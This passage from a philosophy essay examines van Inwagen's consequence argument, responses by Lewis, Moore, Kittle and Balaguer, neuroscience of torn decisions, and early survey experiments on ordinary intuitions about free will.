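*The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (van Inwagen, 1975) gave an early version of this argument, and van Inwagen's book *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) contains three. The version that philosophers discuss most relies on what a University of Notre Dame lecture, *Free will, determinism, & indeterminism*, calls the no choice principle. According to this principle, which seems hard to deny, no one has a choice about the inevitable result of something they have no choice about. The lecturer applies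 it to his own decision not to sing the university's fight song ten minutes from now. He has no choice about the state of the universe at some time when there were dinosaurs. If determinism is true, he also has no choice about the fact that, if the universe was in that state, he will decide not to sing. It would then follow from the principle that he has no choice about his decision.

The formal version uses four symbols. "p & q" means that p and q are both true. "p → q" means "if p, then q", and logicians count it as false only when p is true and q is false. "□p" means that p is necessary, so it would have been true however things had gone, even under different laws of nature. "Np", which van Inwagen added, means "p, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p".

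He gives two rules for N. Alpha lets us infer Np from □p, because no one has a choice about a necessary truth such as 2 + 2 = 4. Beta, the no choice principle, lets us infer Nq from Np and N(p → q).

Let H be a complete description of the world at some moment before people existed, L a statement of all the laws of nature, and D the true statement that James takes Divinity Avenue. The argument has seven lines.

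| Line | In symbols | In words | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □((H & L) → D) | Necessarily, if the past was as H describes and the laws are L, James takes Divinity Avenue | Determinism |
| 2 | □(H → (L → D)) | Necessarily, if H, then if L, then D | Line 1, rearranged |
| 3 | N(H → (L → D)) | No one has a choice about the conditional in line 2 | Line 2 and Alpha |
| 4 | NH | No one has a choice about the remote past | Premise |
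| 5 | N(L → D) | No one has a choice about whether, if the laws are L, James takes Divinity Avenue | Lines 3 and 4, and Beta |
| 6 | NL | No one has a choice about the laws | Premise |
| 7 | ND | No one has a choice about whether James takes Divinity Avenue | Lines 5 and 6, and Beta |

Any other truth could replace D, so if determinism is true, no one has ever had a choice about anything. In *When the Will is Free*, Fischer and Ravizza set out the same seven lines. They describe a kind of incompatibilist who thinks that nobody could reasonably question the premises or Alpha, and that the argument's soundness therefore depends on Beta.

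### The untossed coin

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta was invalid as van Inwagen had stated it. They first derived from Alpha and Beta the rule that if no one has a choice about p, and no one has a choice about q, then no one has a choice about p and q together.

The derivation starts from the logical truth that if p, then if q, then both p and q. By Alpha, no one has a choice about that. If no one has a choice about p either, then by Beta no one has a choice about whether, if q, then both p and q. If no one has a choice about q, then by Beta again no one has a choice about p and q together.

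In McKay and Johnson's example, as told in *A Problem for Counterfactual Sufficiency* (Waldrop 2022), Sally could toss a fair coin but doesn't. The coin does not land heads, and Sally had no choice about that, because she had no way of making it land heads. It doesn't land tails, and she had no choice about that either. The derived rule then implies that she had no choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails. But she did have a choice about that, because she could have tossed it. Since the rule leads from two truths to a falsehood, either Alpha or Beta is invalid, and it is very hard to see how Alpha could be.

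Van Inwagen accepted this, and in 2000 he changed the meaning of N. In a later wording, quoted in *How to Make Beta Better* (Hausmann 2025), he calls a truth "untouchable" if nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, had they done it, the truth might have been false. If Sally had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads, and it might have landed tails. So neither the truth that it does not land heads nor the truth that it does not land tails is untouchable. The counterexample fails because it needs both to be untouchable.

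Beta might still have another counterexample, and van Inwagen says he is much less confident about the new rule than he once was about the old one. Hausmann offers a proof that the new rule is valid. Suppose that p and "if p, then q" are both untouchable. For every person and everything that person is able to do, if he did it, both would still be true, so q would be true as well. Therefore q is untouchable. Apart from rules for "every", the proof needs little more than the assumption that if certain things would be true, so would whatever follows logically from them.

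This proof does not depend on what "able" means. It would work just as well if we replaced "is able to" with "is afraid to" throughout. So Hausmann's result protects the argument from McKay and Johnson's objection, but we learn nothing from it about human abilities. Anyone who accepts his logic but rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises.

The new definition also moves the argument further from ordinary English. Under this definition, someone is able to falsify a claim when he is able to do something such that, if he did it, the claim might be false. Hausmann gives the example of Bart, a barber who is able to shave himself and is doing so. Bart counts as able to falsify the claim that Caesar did not cross the Rubicon, merely because that claim is already false while he is shaving. This doesn't harm the argument, which only concerns truths, but nobody would normally describe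 Bart this way.

Some philosophers keep "would" instead of "might" in the definition of "can render false" and replace Beta with a stricter rule: if no one has a choice about p, and p entails q, then no one has a choice about q. The coin is not a counterexample to this rule, but Waldrop has found a problem with the definition. On the most popular logic of statements about what would happen, if Sally tosses the coin and it happens to land heads, then it is true that it would land heads if she tossed it. The definition then implies that she was able to make it land heads, although tossing a coin gives nobody control over how it lands. Waldrop concludes that philosophers must give up either the definition or that part of the logic.

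### Lewis on breaking the laws

Since the repaired Beta is valid, compatibilists need to explain how James could have been able to do something such that, if he had done it, the laws or the remote past might have been different. David Lewis had already offered one explanation in his 1981 paper "Are We Free to Break the Laws?". Šuster notes in *Arguing about Free Will* that Lewis was answering van Inwagen's 1975 version, which doesn't use Beta, but his explanation also applies to the later versions.

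Lewis admits that if determinism is true and James had taken Oxford Street, some actual law of nature would have been broken. He denies that being able to take Oxford Street would make James able to break a law. Someone able to throw a stone faster than light would be able to break a law, because the throw itself, or something it caused, would violate one. James needs only a weaker ability, to do something that would mean a law had been broken, though not by his act or by anything it caused. Lewis thinks that if James had turned towards Oxford Street, a small breach of the laws would have occurred shortly beforehand, perhaps in his brain. The turn would not have caused the breach, because the breach would already have happened.

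To say this, Lewis has to reject a principle that Pruss (2010) sets out in *Lewis on what we can do*: if I can do something, and something else would be the case if I did it, then I can make that other thing happen. The principle is false as it stands, because I can stay at home tomorrow, and the sun would rise if I did, but I can't make the sun rise. An incompatibilist could restrict the principle to things that would not happen otherwise. Lewis's position then looks more surprising, but I don't think it looks contradictory.

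The seven-line argument has a problem under either sense of ability. Suppose that having a choice about a truth means being able to make it false by one's act or its effects. Then lines 4 and 6 are true. Line 5 is also true, because if James had taken Oxford Street, L would have been false, and a conditional with a false first part counts as true. But line 7 is false, because James would have made D false by taking Oxford Street. So Beta is invalid on this reading. On the weaker reading, which is close to van Inwagen's repaired one, Beta is valid but line 6 is false.

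All of this assumes that James was able to take Oxford Street, which Lewis has not proved. Lewis has explained why a determinist who believes James had that ability need not also think that James could have thrown a stone faster than light.

Other compatibilists reject line 4. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) give several accounts of the ability to do otherwise, including one on which a small breach of the laws would have occurred if the person had acted otherwise, and one on which the past would have been different. In *Ginet's Principle*, van Inwagen (2025) attacks the second idea with Carl Ginet's remark that our freedom is "the freedom to add to the given past". If this is wrong, van Inwagen says, someone may be able to do something after which she could truly say of the actual past that it was not the past. He thinks nobody could have such an ability, but he does not accuse people who disagree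 of denying the obvious.

Van Inwagen also has an argument for people who reject line 6. Suppose the past and the laws of nature determine that Tim will have a third martini at a reception tonight. The next day Sophie, who believes in both determinism and free will, tells him that he ought to have stopped at two, and that he was able to. Van Inwagen says she is crediting Tim with the power to work miracles. When other philosophers objected to the word "miracle", he restated the point without it, as Chalmers would advise. In the new version, Sophie thinks Tim was able to do something he would not do unless an event ruled out by the past and the laws happened first.

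Van Inwagen advises compatibilists to accept this and argue that it is harmless. If the past and the laws fix that Tim will have three martinis, they also fix that he will not use his ability to stop at two, so nobody will ever see a miracle. The ability need not be mysterious either. Suppose the past and the laws fix that a certain window will never break. The window would still break if a brick hit it, and in that case the past and the laws would not have fixed that it would never break.

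Van Inwagen thinks promises are harder for the compatibilist to explain. In his example, you believe in both determinism and free will, and a time traveller has told you that you will answer "Yes" to an important question next week. A friend, whose life depends on the answer, begs you to promise to say "No". You would like to refuse on the grounds that you aren't able to keep the promise, but on your own view you may well be able to. Van Inwagen isn't sure what you should say. The answer seems fairly simple: people should not promise to do what they believe they won't do. A libertarian who trusted the same time traveller would also have to refuse, even if he thought he was able to say "No".

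### "He would have, if he had chosen"

Long before Lewis, compatibilists had tried to say what "could" means. G. E. Moore suggested in *Ethics* (1912) that when we say someone could have done something, we often mean only that he would have done it if he had chosen to. James would have taken Oxford Street if he had chosen to, but he would not have flown home over the rooftops even if he had chosen to. Moore's suggestion therefore separates what James could have done from what he couldn't, even if determinism is true.

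On Moore's account of "able", the consequence argument has a false premise. James was able to take Oxford Street, because he would have taken it if he had chosen to. If determinism is true, either the laws or the remote past would have been different if he had taken it. So he was able to do something that would have required different laws or a different remote past, which the argument assumes no one can do.

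The best-known objection concerns people who can't bring themselves to choose. Keith Lehrer described someone who is offered a bowl of red sweets and has a pathological horror of them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would have taken a sweet if he had chosen to, but he can't bring himself to choose one, so he is not able to take one. If Lehrer is right about this case, someone can satisfy Moore's condition without having the ability.

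We might add that the person must also have been able to choose. But if we apply Moore's account to choosing, we have to say that he would have chosen the sweet if he had chosen to choose it, which leads to the regress that Reid traced to Hobbes. If we leave "able to choose" unexplained, incompatibilists will ask whether anyone is able to choose otherwise if determinism is true, and the dispute over "able" will remain unsettled.

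This objection is convincing against Moore's definition, but it does not show that determinism leaves everyone unable to act otherwise, as the horror of red sweets leaves Lehrer's man unable to take one. Compatibilists need to explain how the two cases differ. Lewis was working on an explanation near the end of his life. Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle report in *Nihil Obstat* that he left an outline of an account on which someone is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to their doing it, where an obstacle is a "robust preventer". A phobia is plausibly an obstacle in this sense. People would not normally think of the state of the world before there were people as an obstacle to walking down Oxford Street, although an incompatibilist might say that if determinism is true, no obstacle could be more effective.

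In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee (2018) thinks Lewis's reply to van Inwagen needs some such account. She defends Lewis against the charge that free action in a deterministic world would require the ability to perform miracles. But she argues that, given his view of what laws are, he can't rule out that people have this ability, and that a broadly conditional account of ability would fix the problem. Incompatibilists tend to reject accounts of that kind, so this defence of Lewis depends on the meaning of "able" as well as on his view of laws.

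### Do both sides mean the same thing by "able"?

One early critic accused van Inwagen of using "could" in two senses. *Discussion of Peter Van Inwagen's "The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism"* compares his 1975 argument with an obviously bad one about Abraham Lincoln. If Lincoln was honest, he couldn't have pocketed the penny. But he could have pocketed it, since he wasn't paralysed and he knew it was worth something. Therefore he wasn't honest. Here "couldn't" means that pocketing the penny would have been inconsistent with his honesty, while "could" refers to what he was physically and mentally able to do.

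The repaired argument does not make this mistake. Hausmann's proof works for any sense of "able", as long as we use the same sense throughout. But we can still ask which sense makes the premises true.

Suppose we say that James was able to do something only if his doing it was consistent with the actual past and the actual laws. Then the argument is sound. But its conclusion adds almost nothing to determinism, which already implies that what James did was the only thing consistent with the past and the laws. A compatibilist can therefore accept the conclusion without giving up any of his beliefs. If we instead use an improved version of Moore's account, one of the premises is false. The philosopher Mark Balaguer concludes that the argument is sound on one reading of "has a choice about" and unsound on another. He also argues, in *The Metaphysical Irrelevance of the Compatibilism Debate*,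 that the definition of free will is irrelevant to which kinds of freedom people have.

Van Inwagen would refuse to choose between these readings. He thinks "able" is an ordinary English word that compatibilists already understand, and he uses it as they do when they say that Sally is able to be in Chicago by noon. If so, he is claiming to have discovered something about an ability that everyone was already talking about, rather than building his conclusion into a definition.

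A disagreement that Hausmann reports helps to show that the argument needs something like this claim. Lewis says that it does not matter what "could have rendered false" means in ordinary language, or even what van Inwagen meant by it, as long as some meaning makes the argument work. Benjamin Schnieder replies that the argument is striking because its premises are intuitively plausible, so we should evaluate it using our intuitive understanding of the phrase. Schnieder seems right to me. People readily agree that nobody can do anything about the distant past because they understand these words in the usual way. If the argument uses the words in a technical sense, that agreement is not much evidence for its premises. But when Schnieder proposed a more natural definition, Hausmann argued that it made Beta invalid. Hausmann doubts that anyone has yet found a version with natural definitions,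 plausible premises and valid logic.

Van Inwagen uses a more exact version of the promise test he applied to the stranded pianist to identify the ordinary sense of "able" he wants. He says the relevant sense is the strongest one for which a promise would be defective if the person making it lacked the belief "I am able to do it". One sense is stronger than another if having the first kind of ability guarantees having the second, but not the other way round.

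Kittle (2021), in *How (Not) To Think About the Sense of 'Able' Relevant to Free Will*, argues that there may be no strongest sense of "able". Suppose Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Being able to do it with one kind of music doesn't guarantee being able to do it with the other, so neither sense is stronger. Combining them doesn't give a stronger sense either, because someone who can memorise the cards while both kinds are playing might be distracted by either one alone. Van Inwagen can't reply that Mary and Marty have the same ability and merely need different conditions for using it, because, as Kittle points out, he is interested in what people are able to do in a particular situation.

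Kittle also denies that responsibility requires the kind of ability one could promise to use. In Kittle's example, Ron is partly paralysed and has about a 10% chance of moving his arm when he tries. When an enemy leans over his hospital bed to taunt him, Ron, to his own surprise, manages to kill him with a blow. Ron could never have promised to do this, but he seems responsible for it. Kittle says it matters more that Ron could very reliably have refrained.

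Kittle's diagnosis relies on the linguist Angelika Kratzer's theory of "can". On this theory, "can" means roughly "can, in view of certain facts", and the context determines which facts. The pianist can play in view of his skill, but not in view of both his skill and the lack of a piano. People can therefore disagree about a sentence containing "can" because they are holding different facts fixed, even though the word isn't ambiguous in the way that "bank" is.

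This is bad for van Inwagen's test, but the two sides may still share an ordinary sense of "able". Kittle borrows an example from Jonathan Franzen's novel *Freedom*. Eliza stayed at a party although she knew her presence would hurt her friend Patty, and Patty tells her, "You could have left". Compatibilists and incompatibilists both understand Patty, and Kittle interprets her as ascribing to Eliza the kind of ability that matters for free will. Both sides could agree to talk about that ability without defining it.

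They would still have to work out which facts Patty holds fixed. These include facts she doesn't know about, because she would presumably take her remark back if she learned that someone had locked the door. An incompatibilist can say that she should also take it back if she learned that the laws and the remote past had determined that Eliza would stay. A compatibilist can reply that the locked door would have kept Eliza in even if she had tried to leave, whereas nothing in the remote past would have. Both responses seem natural extensions of how people use "could", and it isn't obvious that Patty's remark, or our understanding of it, commits us to either.

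So Balaguer seems closer to right about what the argument can settle. Van Inwagen is right that he did not stipulate a meaning for "able", and Kittle's examples do not refute his premises. But the premises are clearly true only on a reading that compatibilists can readily accept, and we don't yet know whether they are true on the ordinary reading. Evidence about how people use "able" might help us find out, but it would not settle whether blaming Eliza requires that she was able to leave given the whole past and the laws of nature, or only given that the door was unlocked and she could walk.

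### What the argument proves

Suppose that determinism is true and that someone was able to do something he didn't do. If we accept Hausmann's logic, it follows that he was able to do something such that, if he had done it, the laws or the remote past might have been different. This holds on any reading of "able", so compatibilists can't avoid it by redefining the word. The result is an argument against free will in a deterministic world only if nobody has such an ability.

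Even then, as Waldrop points out, the seven lines wouldn't strictly establish incompatibilism. They would show only that either determinism is false or no one in fact has free will, but incompatibilists claim that free will is impossible in any deterministic world, including worlds very unlike ours. J. K. Campbell has objected that a deterministic world might always have contained people. Line 4, which is about a time before people existed, wouldn't apply to such a world.

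Van Inwagen's 2025 version is designed to reach the stronger conclusion. He replaces the two premises with general claims about possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The claims cover any world and any other world that might have been actual if someone in the first had done something they were able to do. He assumes that the two worlds have the same laws and are in exactly the same state at some moment. If these assumptions are true at all, he argues, they are necessarily true, because they concern relations between worlds that don't depend on which world is actual. Together with determinism and a principle he considers true by definition, they entail that nobody is able to do anything other than what they do.

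He doesn't call this a demonstration, because both assumptions are substantive metaphysical claims, and neither is provable or so obvious that everyone must accept it. In the paper, he defends only the assumption about the past and leaves the one about the laws for another occasion. Lewis would reject the assumption about the laws, since he thinks James was able to take Oxford Street and that a law would have been broken if James had done so.

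## Separating the question about words from the question about the brain: Balaguer's argument

Balaguer thinks that the dispute over the consequence argument is only about the meaning of "has a choice about", and that the whole debate over compatibilism is likewise only about the meanings of words. Unlike Hume, he thinks there is also a real question about free will, which concerns what happens in people's brains when they decide, and which we can't answer by defining words.

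### Reducing four questions to two

Balaguer begins with four questions:

- What is free will?
- Which kinds of freedom do people have?
- Do people have free will?
- Is free will compatible with determinism?

Balaguer's kinds of freedom are the various things that philosophers have said free will is, and he gives each one a name and a stipulated definition. Humean freedom is, roughly, the ability to act and choose as one desires. Frankfurtian freedom, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is the ability to control which of one's desires one acts on. A smoker exercises it if he resists his craving for a cigarette because he wants to resist it. A person has libertarian freedom if some of her decisions are undetermined but she controls them, so they are not random, and if their being undetermined gives her that control or increases it.

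If we knew that free will is Humean freedom and that people have Humean freedom, we would also know that people have free will. So whether they have free will is not a further question, because we can work out the answer once we know what free will is and which kinds of freedom people have.

To find out whether free will is compatible with determinism, we need to know what free will is and whether that kind of freedom is compatible with determinism. Balaguer thinks that once we define a kind of freedom, it is obvious whether it is compatible. Humean freedom is compatible with determinism, because the past could determine James's desires, and his desires could determine which street he chose. Frankfurtian freedom is compatible too, because the past could also determine the smoker's wish to resist. Libertarian freedom is incompatible by definition. Balaguer knows of no mainstream definition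 that leaves compatibility in doubt, so he concludes that philosophers who argue about compatibility are disagreeing about which definition is correct.

One apparent exception is the definition of free will as the ability to do otherwise, since philosophers have argued for decades about whether determinism rules that out. Balaguer replies that this definition is incomplete because it doesn't specify what the ability to do otherwise is. Once someone specifies it, he argues, it will again be obvious whether determinism rules it out. He makes a similar claim about Frankfurt's stories, which philosophers use to test whether a responsible person must have been able to do otherwise. In these stories, someone acts for his own reasons, but a device that never intervenes would have made him act the same way if he hadn't done so on his own. Because philosophers rely on intuitions about these imaginary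 cases, Balaguer thinks they are investigating the concept of responsibility.

Balaguer probably overstates how obvious the answers are. Someone who accepted Lewis's late account of ability, for example, might still have to think hard about whether the remote past counts as an obstacle. But he allows that a new definition could raise a controversial question of this kind, and says the question would be purely logical. Answering it would tell us what follows from the definition, but not whether any human satisfies it.

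### Wilma

Balaguer explains why he thinks definitions matter so little with a story about two linguists, Carstairs and Caruthers, who have rival theories of what "planet" means. In the story, astronomers have found an object beyond Pluto and called it Wilma. It is a planet under Carstairs's theory but not under Caruthers's. If we count Pluto as the ninth planet, whether there is a tenth depends on which linguist is right.

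The astronomers already know Wilma's size, what it is made of and how it moves. They would learn nothing more about it from hearing that Carstairs had won the argument, so the linguists are not doing astronomy, even though it might seem that way.

In another version of the story, nobody has seen Wilma. An astronomer has suggested that an object like Wilma would explain some irregularities in Pluto's orbit, and his colleagues are arguing over whether there is a tenth planet. Caruthers announces that there isn't one. He has no idea whether Wilma exists, but he is sure that it wouldn't be a planet if it did. Even if he is right, the astronomers still have to look for Wilma.

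Balaguer thinks Hume's definition of liberty helps with the question of free will only in the way that Caruthers helps the astronomers. If free will is the power to act as one chooses, then people obviously have it. But we learn nothing from this about what led James to choose Divinity Avenue. Hume did have a view about what determines people's choices, but he gave a separate argument for it, based on the regularity of human conduct.

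Balaguer thinks it can be worthwhile for philosophers to propose new definitions of free will. Each one describes another kind of freedom that people might have, and investigating whether they have it may teach us something about them. He objects only to treating an argument over which definition is correct as an inquiry into how people decide.

Someone who thinks "free will" refers to Humean freedom could therefore believe both that compatibilism is true and that people have libertarian freedom. She would not be a libertarian in the usual sense, since libertarians are incompatibilists, but she could agree with them about everything that happens when people make decisions.

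### Can we discover that a definition is wrong?

The story of Wilma is convincing if "What is free will?" is a question about how English speakers use a phrase. But it seems that a definition can also turn out to be wrong about more than usage. People talked about water for thousands of years before chemists discovered that it was H2O, and anyone who had defined it as an element was mistaken about the substance as well as the word. Perhaps "free will" likewise refers to whatever happens when people make ordinary choices, and we have yet to find out what that is.

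Balaguer replies by imagining that Martians have been controlling all our choices remotely. If we discovered this, we would conclude that we had never had free will. But if "free will" worked like "water", we should conclude that free will consists in being controlled by Martians. If the liquid in our lakes and pipes turned out not to be H2O, we would conclude that water was something else, not that there was no water.

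This is a good reply to a simple version of the objection. In a more careful version, "free will" refers to whatever control people have when they make ordinary choices, provided that it really is control. The Martians' victims have no control, so this version doesn't imply that they are free.

But Balaguer has another reply, which works against both versions. If the nature of free will depends on what people's choices are like, then we have to study their choices before we can define it. By the time we had a definition, we would already know all the facts about people that it was based on. Similarly, chemists could have reported their discovery about water by saying that the liquid in lakes and rivers is H2O, without using the word "water".

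A definition can also fail by describing something impossible, as some free will sceptics say about definitions that require people to be the ultimate source of their choices. Balaguer agrees that if a kind of freedom is impossible, we have learned that people don't have it. But this again helps to answer which kinds of freedom people have. So evidence about the world may well bear on a definition, but it doesn't follow that we can learn about the world by first working out the right definition.

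### Torn decisions

Balaguer thinks people obviously have most of the kinds of freedom on his list, including the Humean and Frankfurtian kinds. The kinds that require people to respond to reasons are open to some doubt, because psychologists have found that people are often mistaken about why they acted. But he thinks reasons clearly influence many of our decisions. That leaves libertarian freedom as the main open question.

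Disproving determinism would not be enough to show that people have libertarian freedom. If atoms in distant stars decayed at random but everything in human brains was determined, the universe would be indeterministic and nobody would have libertarian freedom. Balaguer therefore considers the narrower threat that no indeterminacy in human decision-making gives people more control.

Balaguer, in *A dialogue on Free Will*, looks for the right kind of indeterminacy in what he calls torn decisions. A person makes a torn decision when she has reasons for two or more options, has no conscious belief about which is best, and chooses one without resolving the matter. For example, a diner who can't decide between chocolate and vanilla ice cream may just choose chocolate. A review of Balaguer's book *Free Will as an Open Scientific Problem* in Philosophical News mentions a more important torn decision,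 the choice between a job offer in one's own town and a move to another city.

Suppose the diner's reasons for choosing chocolate and vanilla are evenly balanced. For her decision to be fully free in the libertarian sense, each flavour must be about equally likely at the moment of choice, given the complete state of the world and the laws of nature. Nothing else may significantly influence which one she chooses. Her reasons can still determine that she will choose one of these two rather than strawberry.

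Suppose instead that some event in her brain, unconnected with her reasons, had made chocolate ninety per cent likely. Her conscious reasons would then have influenced the outcome less than she thought. This is why Balaguer says the right kind of indeterminacy increases her control. In his book he argues that if torn decisions are undetermined in this way, they also meet every other condition for libertarian freedom, so whether people have it is a question for science.

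Critics have concentrated on this step. Campbell (2010), in his review of *Free Will as an Open Scientific Problem*, accepts that people may have as much control over an undetermined torn decision as over one their reasons determine, but he doubts that they have more. If someone faced the same choice a hundred times and always chose the same option, Campbell says, we would think her choices were compulsive, but if she chose each option half the time, we would think they were a matter of luck.

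The reviewer in Philosophical News points out that compatibilists don't want irrelevant brain events to influence people's choices either. In a deterministic world, the diner might choose chocolate because of an unconscious liking for it that fits well with everything else she values. The reviewer thinks she would then be almost as free as if nothing had determined her choice. Balaguer's indeterminacy also plays no part in how she came to have her values and character, which worries many incompatibilists most.

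Balaguer wants some decisions to be determined. In an example Campbell takes from the book, Brandy can order salmon, mushrooms or beef, and her strong preference for beef determines what she orders. Balaguer says that even libertarians should want this, because otherwise Brandy might order something against her wishes. Campbell thinks this commits Balaguer to compatibilism, since Balaguer accepts that Brandy authors and controls a determined decision. Balaguer could reply that this makes him a compatibilist only if "free will" means the sort of control Brandy has, and he regards whether it means that as a question about words.

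But we then need to separate the senses of "control", as with "free". We could say that the diner has control1 if nothing except her conscious reasons influences which flavour she chooses, and control2 if she herself settles which flavour it will be. Balaguer's indeterminacy gives her control1 almost by definition. Critics who call her choice a matter of luck deny that this indeterminacy gives her control2. Brain research might show whether people have control1, but it would not show whether control1 is enough for control2, or how much either is worth.

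### What the evidence can show

In *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) argue that physics gives us no good reason to believe in determinism, either for particles or for brain-sized objects. Determinism requires the universe to be in a completely definite state at every moment. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more precisely a particle's position is defined, the less precisely its momentum is. Potter and colleagues take this to be a fact about the particle, not just about what we can measure, and infer that the universe is never in a completely definite state.

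However, quantum mechanics also has deterministic interpretations, and according to the review in Philosophical News, Balaguer thinks there is no compelling evidence for or against them. Even if Potter and colleagues are right, it doesn't follow that people have libertarian freedom. They themselves say the important question would then be where control comes from, since a person has to bring about the future she wants when physics allows many others.

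Neuroscientists often describe brain processes in terms of probabilities. *Stochasticity in action potential backpropagation*, for example, traces randomness in nerve cells to the opening and closing of ion channels and to the release of chemicals between cells. This randomness affects when the cells fire. Balaguer points out that neuroscience's use of probabilities doesn't show whether the underlying processes are undetermined. People also describe coin tosses in terms of probabilities, and the way a coin lands may be fully determined.

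*A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025) illustrates this with a deterministic equation for noisy decisions. One number in the model represents the influence of past experience, and it defaults to one half when the person has no relevant experience. So a deterministic model can produce something like the even odds of a torn decision.

The best-known evidence against libertarian freedom concerns the readiness potential, a gradual change in the brain's electrical activity that begins about two seconds before people move of their own accord. Benjamin Libet and others took it to show that the brain decides to move before the person is aware of deciding. But according to the Philosophical News review, Balaguer thinks this activity might cause someone to make a torn decision without influencing which option she chooses. To count against libertarian freedom, brain activity before the diner's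 decision would have to favour one flavour over the other.

Jeay-Bizot (2026), in *From intention to action*, reports four studies on whether early brain signals show that a decision has already been made. In one, early signals before decisions that felt spontaneous did not indicate what people would choose. In another, Jeay-Bizot could accurately distinguish brain activity before voluntary decisions from activity in a matched control condition only very close to the movement. Earlier researchers had apparently done so further ahead of the movement, but they had used a comparison that can produce spurious results. Jeay-Bizot concludes that neuroscientists have not yet shown that decisions are present in brain data before people are aware of them.

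In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) tested whether the readiness potential begins when people become aware of an intention to move. They asked 24 students to press a key whenever they felt like it after about three seconds. If the students heard a tone first, they had to stop and say whether they had already been preparing to move. The researchers separated out the trials in which students moved because it was too late to stop. In the rest, the readiness potential before the tone was no different when students said they had been preparing than when they said they hadn't. Their answers were instead related to a weakening of one of the brain's rhythms over the motor cortex shortly before the tone.

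Gavenas and colleagues think the best explanation is that random fluctuations in brain activity build up until they cross a threshold and trigger a movement. If so, the start of the readiness potential is not the moment of decision. They acknowledge that this explanation is contested, because rival models can explain many of the same findings. The students were also choosing when to press a key, which is quite different from choosing between two options they had different reasons for wanting.

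Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, studied something closer to a torn decision. They recorded the brain activity of 49 adults collecting coloured balloons for an imaginary party. Sometimes participants could choose between two colours, and sometimes they had to accept the only colour on offer. In both cases, two of the three brain signals measured rose to about the same level before people indicated that they had decided, and rose more steeply when people decided faster.

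Fong and colleagues interpret this as noisy evidence accumulating until it reaches a threshold. On one theory they discuss, noise is the main influence when people have no strong reason to prefer either option. But they analyzed how people reached a decision, not why they chose pink over green, and some participants may have preferred pink. They also cite studies that detected signals of which option people would choose before they acted. Such results would count against Balaguer's hypothesis only if the people felt torn and had not yet decided when the signals appeared.

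Even if noise tips the balance in torn decisions, this may not help libertarians. Suppose a random release of chemicals in the diner's brain causes her to decide on chocolate a tenth of a second later. An event that was not one of her reasons has then determined her decision. Balaguer's condition rules this out, because it requires the decision itself to be undetermined. None of these experiments can show whether a torn decision is itself undetermined or is determined by an earlier random event.

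Balaguer is therefore right that the question is open, but evidence against libertarian freedom is easier to imagine than evidence for it. If researchers could reliably predict from earlier brain activity which option people would choose when they felt torn, few torn decisions would be undetermined in his sense. If they couldn't, the decisions might be undetermined, or the researchers might need better instruments.

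### Is responsibility a question of labels?

Many people care about free will because they want to know whom it is right to blame. Balaguer accepts that there is a moral question about which kinds of freedom responsibility requires, and that it may be extremely important. But he argues that answering it wouldn't teach us anything about how people make decisions, or anything else about people.

Balaguer labels the kinds of freedom F1, F2 and so on, and for each he defines a kind of responsibility (R1, R2 and so on) that requires that kind of freedom and no other. Suppose that people meet all the other conditions for responsibility, and that we have found that they have Humean freedom but not libertarian freedom. They are then Hume-responsible but not libertarian-responsible. If we still don't know whether they are morally responsible, Balaguer says, that is because we don't know which of these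 kinds of responsibility is moral responsibility, not because we are missing a fact about them.

A judge who has to sentence a thief could reasonably object that calling him Hume-responsible but not libertarian-responsible doesn't tell her whether it would be fair to punish him. She may already know that he did what he wanted and that the past determined his decision, in which case these terms only give new names to what she knows.

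Balaguer anticipates this question about fairness. He says each kind of responsibility presumably has its own kind of fairness, so punishing the thief might be fair in one sense and unfair in another. He thinks that if the judge asks which kind is real fairness, she can only be asking about the ordinary notion of fairness, and so about the meaning of a word.

This is the weakest part of his argument, because the same reasoning would turn almost any moral disagreement into a disagreement about words. Chalmers's Kantian and consequentialist could agree that a harmless lie was wrong1, because it broke a duty, but not wrong2, because it did no harm. They would still disagree about whether the liar ought to have told it. Chalmers considers this a bedrock dispute, and the judge's question about punishment may be one too.

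Balaguer might accept this consequence. Campbell quotes a passage from Balaguer's book saying that all so-called metaphysical questions are empirical, logical or factually empty. But the story about Wilma doesn't support such a general claim. The astronomers can stop once they know all about Wilma, because nothing they have to do depends on whether it is a planet. The judge, however, could know all about the thief and still have to decide what to do with him.

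The critic can also say that the debate was always about this moral question. According to a review of *Moral Psychology, Volume 4*, Gunnar Björnsson and Derk Pereboom think that traditional debates are about the kind of free will that makes people deserve praise or blame in the basic sense. If they are right, we can't set the moral question aside and expect brain research to answer the main question about free will.

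In his dialogue, Balaguer says he thinks most people have compatibilist intuitions about some cases and incompatibilist intuitions about others, because the ordinary concept of free will is "something of a mess". He says the same about moral responsibility, and concludes that there is no uniquely correct answer to whether it requires libertarian freedom. This strengthens the judge's objection. If the ordinary notion of fairness is equally imprecise, she could learn everything about how people use these words and still not know whether to punish the thief. She would have to consider something else, such as whether prison would do any good, or whether anyone should suffer for a decision that the past had fixed.

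## What ordinary speakers mean by "free will": the survey experiments

Philosophers on both sides claim that ordinary people already agree with them. Kane says that most people start out as incompatibilists and give up the view only when clever philosophers argue them out of it. The compatibilist William Lycan says that compatibilism is the only position an impartial observer could rationally hold. Hardly anyone had tested these claims about how people think until the early 2000s. If the free will debate is about the ordinary meaning of a phrase, asking the people who use the phrase should help.

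### The predicted bank robber

Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005), in *Surveying Freedom*, found that they couldn't just ask students whether free will is compatible with determinism, because some students thought "determinism" meant the lack of free will and many others thought it meant being resolute. So they described a deterministic world without using the word. Two of the four researchers were compatibilists and two were incompatibilists, which gave them some protection against slanting the description.

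In their story, people in the next century discover all the laws of nature and build a supercomputer that can deduce the future from those laws and the current state of the world. In 2150, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, the computer deduces that he will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does. In other versions, Jeremy saves a child from a burning building or goes jogging. Most students thought the story was impossible, so the researchers told them to imagine that such a computer existed anyway. Each student read one version and answered one main question about Jeremy. The table shows how many said yes.

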